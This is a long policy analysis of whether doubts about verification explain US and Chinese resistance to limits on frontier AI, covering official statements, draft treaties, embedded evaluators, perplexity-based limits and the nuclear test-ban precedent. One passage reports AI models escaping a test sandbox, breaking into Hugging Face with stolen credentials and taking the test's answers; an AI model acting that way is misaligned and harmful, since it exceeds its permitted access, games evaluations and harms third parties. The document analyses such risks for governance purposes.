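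Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has called for oversight more strongly than any other Chinese official. His ministry runs China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence. He wants the state to control AI more tightly while China advances as fast as it can. In an article published the same weekend as Amodei's essay, he described six principal risks of AI, including a threat to the political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he proposed a platform for supervising AI security, stronger security reviews and faster legislation. But he also wanted more research on chips and basic software, and he opposed "hegemonism and technological barriers". In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026),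 Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and quotes Xi's instruction to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing it.

Two diplomats had made similar points that summer. In June, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). In August, Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's AI coordinator, warned against letting a few countries or companies monopolise AI resources (Sun, 2026, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*). The table sorts these official statements by the reason given, as the earlier table did for American ones.

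| Reason given | Speaker and date | Subject | Argument | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rights | Ma, September 2025 | Global governance | Every country may develop AI and should have an equal say | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Opposition to confrontation | Mao, June 2026 | US-China rivalry | AI should not divide the major powers | Zhao |
| Opposition to confrontation | Guo, 14 September 2026 | Calls for a slowdown | Fear and rivalry hamper governance | Xinhua |
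| Foreign dominance | Xi, July 2026 | Global governance | No single country should dominate AI | DW, Fortune |
| Foreign dominance | Sun, August 2026 | Global governance | A few countries or companies should not monopolise AI | Sun |
| Foreign dominance | Commerce Ministry, September 2026 | US claims that Chinese firms copied American models | The claims are groundless and Washington wants a monopoly | Castillo and Chan |
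| Foreign dominance | Commerce Ministry, September 2026 | Amodei's essay | The United States seeks technological hegemony | Stan |
| Several: foreign dominance, rivalry | Chen, September 2026 | AI security in China | China must keep the initiative and oppose technological barriers | China Daily, Cowhig |

Officials object to dominance by one country or a few in five of the eight statements, and they don't discuss how to check compliance in any of them. The statements are not independent evidence, since Chinese officials repeat their leader's wording, and Sun quoted Xi in each of his four main points. Only Guo's remark and the Commerce Ministry's second one were responses to a proposal to slow down. These officials haven't used the verification argument, so it would be wrong to accuse them of using it as a pretext.

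The Chinese demand that comes closest to doubting compliance is for proof that any rules bind American companies. Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state television broadcaster, made this demand in a 30 August post about the September talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account offered only "substantive" talks in return, so even full proof would not have committed Beijing to a limit. It also insisted that all parties jointly draw the line between security threats and ordinary competition, which suggests that Beijing might accept a limit it helped to write.

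### Whether a limit would freeze the American lead

The Chinese suspicion is that a slowdown would keep China in second place. Whether it would depends on the kind of limit and on how fast China would otherwise advance. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, as McGuire estimated, and let *s* be China's speed as a multiple of America's. Measured in months of progress at the current American speed, the gap after *T* months without a limit is

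8 + (1 − *s*)*T*.

China catches up after 32 months if it is a quarter faster (*s* = 1.25), but the gap doubles to 16 months in that time if it is a quarter slower (*s* = 0.75). The table shows how three limits would change those results if both countries comply.

| Limit | Gap after 32 months if China is faster | Gap after 32 months if China is slower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16 |
| Both stop where they are | 8 | 8 |
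| Both slow to half the current American speed | 8 | 8 |
| Neither may pass the current American level | 0 | 0 |

A halt or a speed limit would preserve the American lead if China were catching up, but would protect China if it were falling behind. A fixed ceiling would let China catch up in either case. The suspicion is therefore reasonable about a speed limit if Chinese leaders expect to catch up, as McGuire says they do, but it is wrong about limits in general.

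Chip controls could make China fall further behind even while both countries obeyed a half-speed limit. If the controls held China to a quarter of the current American speed, after 32 months the gap would again be 16 months. A Chinese negotiator who raises chip controls in safety talks is therefore asking about the terms of the limit. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked Castillo and Chan what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to frontier compute.

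The calculation leaves out the danger a limit is meant to reduce. If AI systems were about to start improving themselves, the leader might pull far ahead, and the follower would have a strong reason to want a halt. Beijing's cool response suggests that its leaders either don't expect this soon or think no halt would last.

The suspicion also fits Amodei's essay better than American policy, since Trump rejected the slowdown within two days.

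### The talks in Geneva and the American suspicion

Many Americans suspect that China supports AI governance in order to catch up. McGuire's main evidence for this is the Geneva meeting of May 2024. He recalls that the United States sent leading technical experts who described the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about American controls on AI chips. His post at the National Security Council (NSC) meant he was well placed to know what happened, but it also gave him a stake in how people judge the meeting.

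Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University gives a milder account in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). He writes that the two sides discussed the risks of AI, global governance mechanisms and "issues of mutual concern". He calls the meeting a cautious but meaningful step and does not mention a quarrel over chips. The Chinese government's statement did stress American restrictions, so McGuire is probably right that the diplomats raised them. The accounts differ over whether the diplomats discussed much else.

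Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) casts doubt on McGuire's contrast between experts and diplomats. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, and officials from the NSC and the State Department led the American one. The paper finds that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva, and that neither country has an institution with both the knowledge to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. If that is right, China's choice of diplomats is weak evidence of bad faith.

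Chinese proposals partly support the American suspicion. Sun Xiaobo wants countries to encourage open-source AI and break "resource bottlenecks", and Chen wants them to share technological achievements. China would catch up more easily if it got all this. But its officials ask for these things openly, and poorer countries would benefit from them too.

The events of September count against a stronger form of the suspicion, in which Dodge and Hochberg expected China to favour AI arms control because it would slow the leader. Beijing could have welcomed the American executives' call for a slowdown and rejected the passages about chips, but it attacked the whole package. Its response is more consistent with McGuire's view that China wants technology and does not want to be bound.

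### Scholars, companies and the public

In China, as in the United States, scholars discuss verification much more than officials do. Some Chinese scholars have written a paper about it with American colleagues. After Anthropic called for a conditional pause in June 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai argued in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that laboratories could train models secretly in private data centres, and that no independent body existed to check them. They also pointed to the Pentagon's agreements of 1 May with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks, which outsiders cannot see. American sceptics make a similar complaint about China.

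The Fudan researchers also objected that models would pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated, and that a pause could not cover thousands of small developers. They noted that Anthropic had filed to go public three days before it called for the pause. They wrote that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. If they are right about that, better monitoring would remove only one of the obstacles.

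Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, is more hopeful. She thinks the main obstacles to cooperation against misuse by terrorists and criminals are more political than technical. She also criticises her own government for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks, which has left Washington to propose many of the topics.

The views of Chinese companies are harder to find. Xiao reports that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, who run two leading developers, have spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, gave his personal view in a blog post, which *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates. He expects AI to match his programming skill within a year, but thinks slowing his work would be pointless because other companies would carry on. He also does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI cheaply. His reasoning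 resembles a sincere objection about compliance, since he races because he expects everyone else to keep racing.

ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) cites consultants who say the Chinese public likes AI and sees a slowdown as an American attempt to get ahead. One of them, Paul Triolo, says there is little public discussion of AI as a threat to human existence, although Chinese safety researchers worry about loss of control. These are impressions, not survey results, but they suggest that Xi would face little public pressure to accept a limit.

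### Arms control and the fear of inspection

The Chinese military strategists whom McGuire cites regard arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. On this view, a treaty preserves the balance of power at signing, and the weaker party gives up its chance to change it. The strategists are therefore objecting to the limit itself, and perfect monitoring would make the treaty worse for the weaker party by ensuring that it complied. But McGuire reports their writings only briefly, and military theorists do not necessarily speak for the government.

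A weaker country also has more to fear from inspection. If inspectors reveal the positions of ten missiles, a country with 20 loses the secrecy of half its force, while a country with 1,000 loses the secrecy of only 1 per cent. Sun Chenghao considers nuclear weapons and other strategic systems too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term, and he also names verification and the lack of trust as difficulties. Long before, Soviet officials complained that inspection was a form of spying.

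McGuire accuses China of smuggling American chips, so inspectors counting AI chips there could also embarrass Beijing by finding any smuggled ones and recording how many there were and where. Washington could use that information to tighten its export controls. Chen's article suggests that his ministry might object, since he warns that foreign intelligence agencies already use AI to collect China's data and trade secrets.

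China does not reject foreign inspection on principle. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspectors to visit its chemical industry. In late August and early September 2026, senior figures from the organisation that enforces the convention visited three sites in north-eastern China, at Beijing's invitation, to inspect the disposal of chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned there (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026*, 2026). China had little to lose from the visit, because it drew attention to Japan's conduct.

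### Nvidia's H20 chip

The clearest evidence of Beijing's attitude to monitoring hardware predates these debates about a slowdown. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia resume selling it to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for location tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or that anyone could control them remotely.

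The regulator objected to intrusion by a rival, not to the risk that monitoring would fail. A chip that could not report its position accurately would have worried the regulator less. Some verification proposals require similar tracking. Remote shutdown would go beyond monitoring by letting the rival enforce its rules without China's consent.

The tracking that American lawmakers wanted would also have helped enforce export controls, which restrict China alone. The dispute therefore does not show that Beijing would refuse similar devices under a treaty that bound both countries. But equal terms would be hard to arrange. American companies design most of these chips, and American data centres do not run on Chinese ones, so China would have no equivalent source of information about those data centres. China would need a device that both sides had designed or could take apart.

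The regulator may also have had commercial motives. Suspicion of American chips helps Chinese manufacturers, and the summons gave Beijing something to bargain with. But the fear of hidden access has continued. In 2026 a Chinese government database listed what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model, according to Xiao.

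### What the lack of open debate conceals

Former officials such as McGuire describe the arguments inside the American government, but outsiders have no comparable record of what Chinese leaders say to one another. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Chen wants a limit that the industrial ministries oppose, or whether anyone has told Xi what monitoring would satisfy China. Bloomberg describes Yuyuantantian as an account that often signals official thinking, but that does not show which officials approved its conditions.

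China's leaders may not have assigned the question of verification to anyone, which would explain Beijing's silence on it more simply than bargaining or a lack of interest would. Asia Society counts more than half a dozen Chinese bodies with a stake in AI and finds none clearly in charge of judging the risks of frontier models. In July 2026 Chinese officials were still asking what the talks would cover, partly so they could decide whom to send.

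Censorship also distorts the views that become public. A Chinese scholar who favoured admitting American inspectors might not be able to publish the argument, so its absence is weak evidence that few people hold it. In his blog post, Liu broke off a passage about AI and communism because he worried it would not get past the censors.

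## Whether stronger verification proposals changed either government's position

If doubts about verification are keeping the United States and China from accepting a limit on AI development, better ways of checking compliance should make them more willing to accept one. Between November 2025 and early December 2026, researchers and AI companies published a draft treaty, a petition, a plan to place outside evaluators inside companies, and a study of verification with both American and Chinese authors. Neither government accepted a limit in that time, but none of the proposals gave either government a finished way to check on the other.

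### A treaty that counts chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, wrote the most detailed proposal. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a full draft treaty. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge of the treaty.

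Under MIRI's proposal, governments would first locate existing chips using supply records, intelligence, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. They would track new chips from the factory, which MIRI considers practical because the supply chain is concentrated. They would then monitor how the chips were used, starting with whether they were training new models or running old ones. The proposal would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier, and inspectors would enforce those restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers.

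The lower threshold would be much harder to police than the upper one. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible figure for a recent data-centre chip. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take 1,000 chips about 29 days, and a run of 10²² would take ten chips the same time. Inspectors have a fair chance of noticing that 1,000 chips are missing from the records, but they would be less likely to notice ten, which would fit in two servers.

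MIRI believes its agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but warns that advances in AI could weaken it. It also concedes that the political will does not exist, that the agreement would give up the American lead, and that verification could leak sensitive information. The agreement's upper compute threshold is strict even by 2025 standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much. A government could fully trust the monitoring and still reject such a ban.

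### Evaluators and auditors inside companies

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees petitioned Washington to help develop tools for pacing AI. Their petition, "Pacing the Frontier", contained no verification scheme, so it gave the two governments no new way to verify a limit (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the 1,224 signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition.

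Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) made a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. These embedded evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He called this access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it immediately. Next, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that their governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

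An evaluator inside a company could learn things that satellites and chip counts cannot reveal, such as a more efficient training method. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that evaluators from several organisations monitor how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the evaluators had started work by November. Unlike the MIRI scheme, this one is in operation, but so far it shows only that an American company can admit evaluators of its own choosing.

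An assessment published on 5 November shows how hard it would be to extend such access to a rival. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

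Under a treaty, Beijing would have to either accept the evaluators' conclusions without seeing most of their evidence or send its own evaluators. Anthropic would presumably resist Chinese evaluators more strongly than it resisted publication. Its resistance to publication shows that disclosure is already a problem between an American company and American evaluators, before any foreign government is involved.

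Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that some of the audits are independent and that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. Outside auditors could check whether a company followed its own safety procedures, but the reported terms do not cap development or admit anyone from China. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

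### Three ways to verify a claim

The newest proposal, and the one most directly concerned with the two governments, is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026). It examines how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into claims that someone can check. For example, a promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to verify, but inspectors could test a claim that no training run at a particular site had exceeded 10²⁵ operations.

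Shih and her co-authors discuss three approaches. Oversight-based verification broadly depends on people, such as auditors, inspectors or embedded evaluators. Proof-based verification uses technical evidence, such as a cryptographic record that lets an outsider confirm that a program ran as declared without seeing its contents. Infrastructure-based verification uses the chips and data centres themselves, such as through devices that report how busy a cluster is. Each approach can cover weaknesses in the others. For example, a device keeps recording after inspectors leave, and inspectors can check it for signs of tampering.

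Shih and colleagues say that these methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. They also suggest ways for the two countries to do research on verification that both would trust. Experts from both countries agreed on a list of approaches worth developing, but did not claim to have a system ready for use. Their paper appeared only eleven days before 5 December, far too late to expect a change of policy by then.

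### Disagreement over what to measure

Late in 2026 the leading American companies were still debating which quantity a limit should use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of text. If the model gives the correct next piece of text the probability *pᵢ* at each of *N* points, its loss and perplexity are

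loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in six, the perplexity falls to 6. Developers could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Perplexity has an advantage over the compute thresholds in MIRI's treaty because a limit on it would reflect at least the efficiency gains made in pretraining. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

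On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which publishes Anthropic's figures and describes three drawbacks of using perplexity. One is that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it is the weaker model.

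Kaplan also warned that developers could very easily make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) likewise argued that developers could cheat. They wrote that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that its perplexity would understate its ability because it would predict ordinary text badly. They still thought the limit would do some good as part of a larger scheme.

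Kaplan wants to track perplexity along with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Measuring any of these requires access to the model or its developer. A foreign inspector who asked for a model's perplexity would also need some assurance that the developer had handed over its real model and not a deliberately weakened copy.

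OpenAI's leaders nevertheless went further. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. The appeal was to companies, and it gave governments no agreed quantity to verify. Either government could honestly say that it was too early to judge a monitoring system, since nobody had settled what it should monitor.

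### The timeline of proposals and positions

The table sets the proposals beside the main official positions and the incidents that might also have influenced them.

| Date | Proposal or incident | Official positions and actions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | | Kratsios rejects centralised international control of AI, and Ma defends every country's right to develop it |
| November 2025 | MIRI's draft treaty | |
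| February 2026 | | Kratsios "totally" rejects global governance of AI |
| May 2026 | | Washington arranges early access to American models, and Trump and Xi agree to a dialogue |
| June to mid-July 2026 | | Washington restricts some new American models, and Xi calls for human control and early warning |
| Late July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face, and AI employees publish their petition | Trump says he is looking at controls but that the country must lead |
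| 30 August 2026 | | A Chinese state media account demands proof that rules bind American companies |
| 12–14 September 2026 | Amodei proposes embedded evaluators and a slowdown | Both governments reject a slowdown |
| 25–26 September 2026 | | The governments announce a regular dialogue and an incident channel, and Trump again rejects "brakes" |
| 29 September 2026 | The White House Accord | Washington backs voluntary audits |
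| 19 November 2026 | | Xi calls for human control of AI, and Bessent reports an understanding on military decisions |
| 22 November – 4 December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic debate perplexity, and Shih and her co-authors publish their paper | |

Both governments became more willing to talk during these fourteen months, but neither moved noticeably closer to a cap. Kratsios held the same view of global governance three months after MIRI's draft as he had two months before it. China's main themes, the right to develop and opposition to dominance by one country, also stayed the same.

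### No public argument about verification

Seventeen of the 22 official remarks in the earlier tables came after MIRI's draft. In those 17, no official cites an advance in verification as a reason to reconsider a limit or rejects a proposed scheme as unworkable. But these are only prominent public remarks. Officials may have discussed the schemes in hearings, technical papers or private meetings, so the remarks can't rule out that a scheme changed someone's mind in either government.

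The reaction to Amodei's September essay is the most informative case, because he identified embedded evaluators as the way to verify a slowdown and both governments replied within two days. Neither Trump nor Guo asked who would choose the evaluators or whether China would admit them, as an official worried mainly about cheating could have done. But the essay's passages on chip controls gave Beijing another reason to dismiss it.

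Beijing had come closer to discussing verification two weeks earlier, in the state media post that demanded third-party audits of American companies. The White House Accord met part of that demand a month later, but only through voluntary promises. Beijing had already agreed to a regular dialogue by then, so the Accord cannot have led to that agreement. China's response will be more informative if Washington gives the Accord legal force, because the demand will then be closer to being met.

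If the proposals influenced any officials, the most likely are the 17 Democratic senators who asked Trump to consider a mutual pause. They wrote within days of Amodei's essay. But they asked for common rules on testing, and the accounts of their appeal do not connect it to any new way of detecting violations.

The two governments agreed to measures that resemble a proposal involving little verification. On 23 July, Matt Sheehan (2026) argued in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding agreements with strong enforcement were probably unachievable. He recommended "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons while the two share information about new threats and methods for testing models. The September incident channel and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November fit this approach closely. Sheehan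 may not have influenced either government, but both took the steps that required the least confidence in the other's compliance.

### Danger as a rival explanation

Governments may respond more to frightening events than to better monitoring. If so, their positions should shift after a dangerous capability emerges or an accident occurs, even if verification has not improved. Two developments in 2026 allow a rough test: the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models and the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

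According to Nolan, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system broke out of their isolated test environment during a cybersecurity test. They found an unknown vulnerability that gave them access to the internet, then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own models. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

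The incident cannot explain why the two governments agreed to talk, because they did so in May and OpenAI disclosed the attack in July. Xi's call for early warning and emergency response, on 17 July, also seems to have come before the disclosure. The incident better explains what they agreed in September. A channel for reporting AI incidents addresses the risk of a system attacking computers in another country, but it does not verify compliance with a limit. In a preview of the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the agenda to concern about catastrophic risks.

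It is less clear whether Mythos prompted the agreement to talk. In May, Sacks expected Chinese models to have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, which implies that American models already had them. Bessent wanted the dialogue to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which fits a worry about hacking. American officials had therefore probably begun to worry about models like Mythos before the agreement, but neither man named Mythos as the reason for it. Washington suspended the later Mythos 5 after the agreement, so the suspension cannot have prompted it.

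Trump and Xi's meeting schedule explains the timing of the announcements at least as well as danger does, since each came during or soon after one of their meetings. Leaders like to have something to announce when they meet. Danger may still have influenced which agreements their officials prepared.

The dangers of AI had a more visible effect on American domestic policy. On 5 May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached voluntary agreements to examine leading developers' models before release, according to the consultancy EY. In the summer the administration restricted several new models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found capabilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

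These steps show that the administration would interfere with American companies when it saw a specific danger, without waiting for proof that China was doing the same. But the steps restricted who could use finished models and did not stop anyone from training better ones. A government protecting its lead could also have good reason to keep its companies' most powerful models away from foreigners.

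Concern for the US lead over China also weakened domestic rules. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models, telling reporters that the country was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). The draft had proposed a 90-day review, but industry figures, including Sacks, objected, and the version Trump signed in June allowed only 30 days, according to the trade publication PPC Land. No treaty was involved, so doubts about Chinese compliance cannot explain the change, although Trump may have assumed that China would not impose a similar delay.

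Danger and verification can both help explain a change in a government's position. A frightened government values a mutual limit more, so by the earlier arithmetic it can tolerate more undetected cheating. An accident could therefore make an existing monitoring system good enough without improving it. Wagman proposes a pact that would take advantage of this, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

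### How much an unchanged position proves

The proposals were a weak test because they gave a sincere government so little reason to move. Suppose that a government which would accept a well-monitored limit has a 5 per cent chance of changing its position within a year of seeing an untested proposal. A government that prefers to race has a 1 per cent chance, perhaps because it misjudges its own interests. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely, and then saw no change, should put the chance that the government prefers racing at

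0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51 per cent.

The observer has learned almost nothing. Suppose instead that the government has seen a finished system work, and that a sincere government would then have a 60 per cent chance of changing its position. If the government still does not change its position, the probability that it prefers racing rises to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.40), or about 71 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the quality of the proposal matters more than the government's silence.

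No scheme of this kind has worked between rival states at scale, and nobody has offered either government a finished system. Several of the proposals were not advances in verification. The petition asked for tools that did not exist, the Accord concerned American companies, and perplexity is a quantity to limit, not a way to check the limit. Considering the proposals together does not make the test much stronger, because a sincere government could have ignored all of them for the same reason. Governments also take time to study technical proposals, and even MIRI's draft was only about a year old in December 2026.

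The test also assumes that the governments object to limits because of verification, but their leaders have seldom said so in public. A government that refuses because it dislikes the terms or does not believe in the danger has no reason to respond to better monitoring. If its position did not change, that would be consistent with its stated reasons and would not be evidence of a pretext.

### What a fair test would require

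A better test would start with a specific limit that bound both sides equally. Before any trial, each government would privately give a neutral party its conditions for accepting the limit: the share of violations inspectors must catch, how quickly they must catch them, and the most intrusive access it would allow at its own sites. The neutral party would then know if either government raised its standard after seeing the results. Because the conditions would stay secret, stating them would not weaken either government's bargaining position.

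Experts from both countries would next test the system together, much as American and Soviet scientists did with seismic instruments in the 1980s. One team would run forbidden training jobs among permitted ones at a test data centre while the other tried to find them. The number of trials would depend on the detection rate each government needed, which in the earlier example was 75 per cent for one and 97 per cent for the other. If inspectors found every hidden run, 11 trials would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that they could catch at least 75 per cent of violations, and 99 trials would be enough to show the same for 97 per cent.

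A trial at a declared site would not test whether inspectors can find undeclared sites, which sceptics fear most. The teams could test this by hiding a cluster of chips in a third country and searching for it with satellites, sales records and electricity data. They would also have to measure how much secret information the monitoring exposes. Each side could give its own specialists everything the monitoring system had collected at a real commercial site and ask them to extract as many secrets as they could.

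The governments would then decide whether to accept the original limit with a system that met the conditions they had set. This would take perhaps a year, and the result would be easier to interpret if neither country changed its chip controls in the meantime. A government that accepted would have shown that its doubts were sincere. One that refused would have to name something else that had changed, such as the size of the lead or its view of the danger, or others would have good reason to suspect that it preferred to race. A refusal to state conditions at all would be harder to interpret, though less so if the government's rival had already stated its own.

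## How the objection fared in the nuclear test ban talks

American and Soviet officials argued for more than three decades about how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Their dispute is the best historical evidence on whether a government that objects to verification changes its mind when monitoring improves. In 1958 scientists thought that about 170 staffed stations around the world could identify most underground explosions of five kilotons or more. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) By the mid-1980s supporters of a ban thought that 10 to 15 unstaffed stations inside the Soviet Union could identify explosions of about one kiloton. Opponents in Washington still argued that Moscow could cheat.

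### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Instruments can easily detect a nuclear explosion in the air, the sea or space by its light, sound, radioactive debris or X-rays. Most of the evidence of an underground explosion is vibration, which earthquakes also produce.

Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes in several ways. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards, so the first wave to reach every seismometer is a compression. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, so some instruments first record a compression and others a stretching. Explosions also put a smaller share of their energy into waves that travel along the earth's surface than earthquakes do. Location and depth immediately rule out many events as explosions. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a study from the mid-1980s, more than 90 per cent of earthquakes happen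 beneath the deep ocean or more than 30 kilometres down, far deeper than anyone can drill.

These methods work less well for small explosions, because fewer stations record a clear signal and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. A government could also muffle a test by conducting it in dry, loose sediment, which may reduce the signal to a tenth of what it would be in hard rock. In theory, a large enough cavity could reduce the signal to a hundredth, so that a 100-kiloton test would look like a one-kiloton test. Supporters of a ban replied that this technique, called decoupling, would require a hole 150 metres across and two kilometres down, which nobody had ever dug in hard rock.

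Inspectors who visited the site of a suspicious tremor might find radioactive gas or cracked ground. But seismometers could locate the tremor only to within 10 to 25 kilometres, so the inspectors might have to search a large area.

### The Geneva experts and the new data

Scientists from both blocs proposed the 170-station network at the Conference of Experts in Geneva in the summer of 1958. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the scientists expected it to detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Their report left unclear who would staff the stations and how the monitoring organisation would decide on inspections, but it encouraged President Dwight Eisenhower to suspend American testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a full ban on 31 October.

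The Eisenhower administration soon lost confidence in the network. On 5 January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced that data from recent American tests made underground explosions look much harder to tell from earthquakes. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned privately that the Soviets would see the reversal as a "breach of faith". Then Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, proposed that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In July Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that inspectors would have to visit the sites of about 1,715 tremors a year to have a real chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that underground tests appeared impossible to control.

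The Soviet delegation dismissed the new findings as an attempt to prevent agreement. The delegation was right to question the data, because Air Force analysts had substantially overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. They had classified their work so highly that the mistake took several years to come to light. But decoupling had survived close theoretical scrutiny. Harold Brown, a physicist advising the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that Soviet scientists accepted it in private but denied it in public sessions.

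The American government also funded Project Vela, a large programme to improve seismic monitoring, which found that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes than the Americans had supposed. Officials who wanted only an excuse to keep testing would have had little reason to fund this research, although a long research programme can also postpone a decision.

### How many inspections were enough

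The negotiators then argued for years about how often each side could inspect the sites of suspicious tremors on the other's territory. At first the Soviet Union wanted a veto over every inspection. Khrushchev suggested in May 1959 that a fixed annual number would make a veto unnecessary, but did not think it needed to be large.

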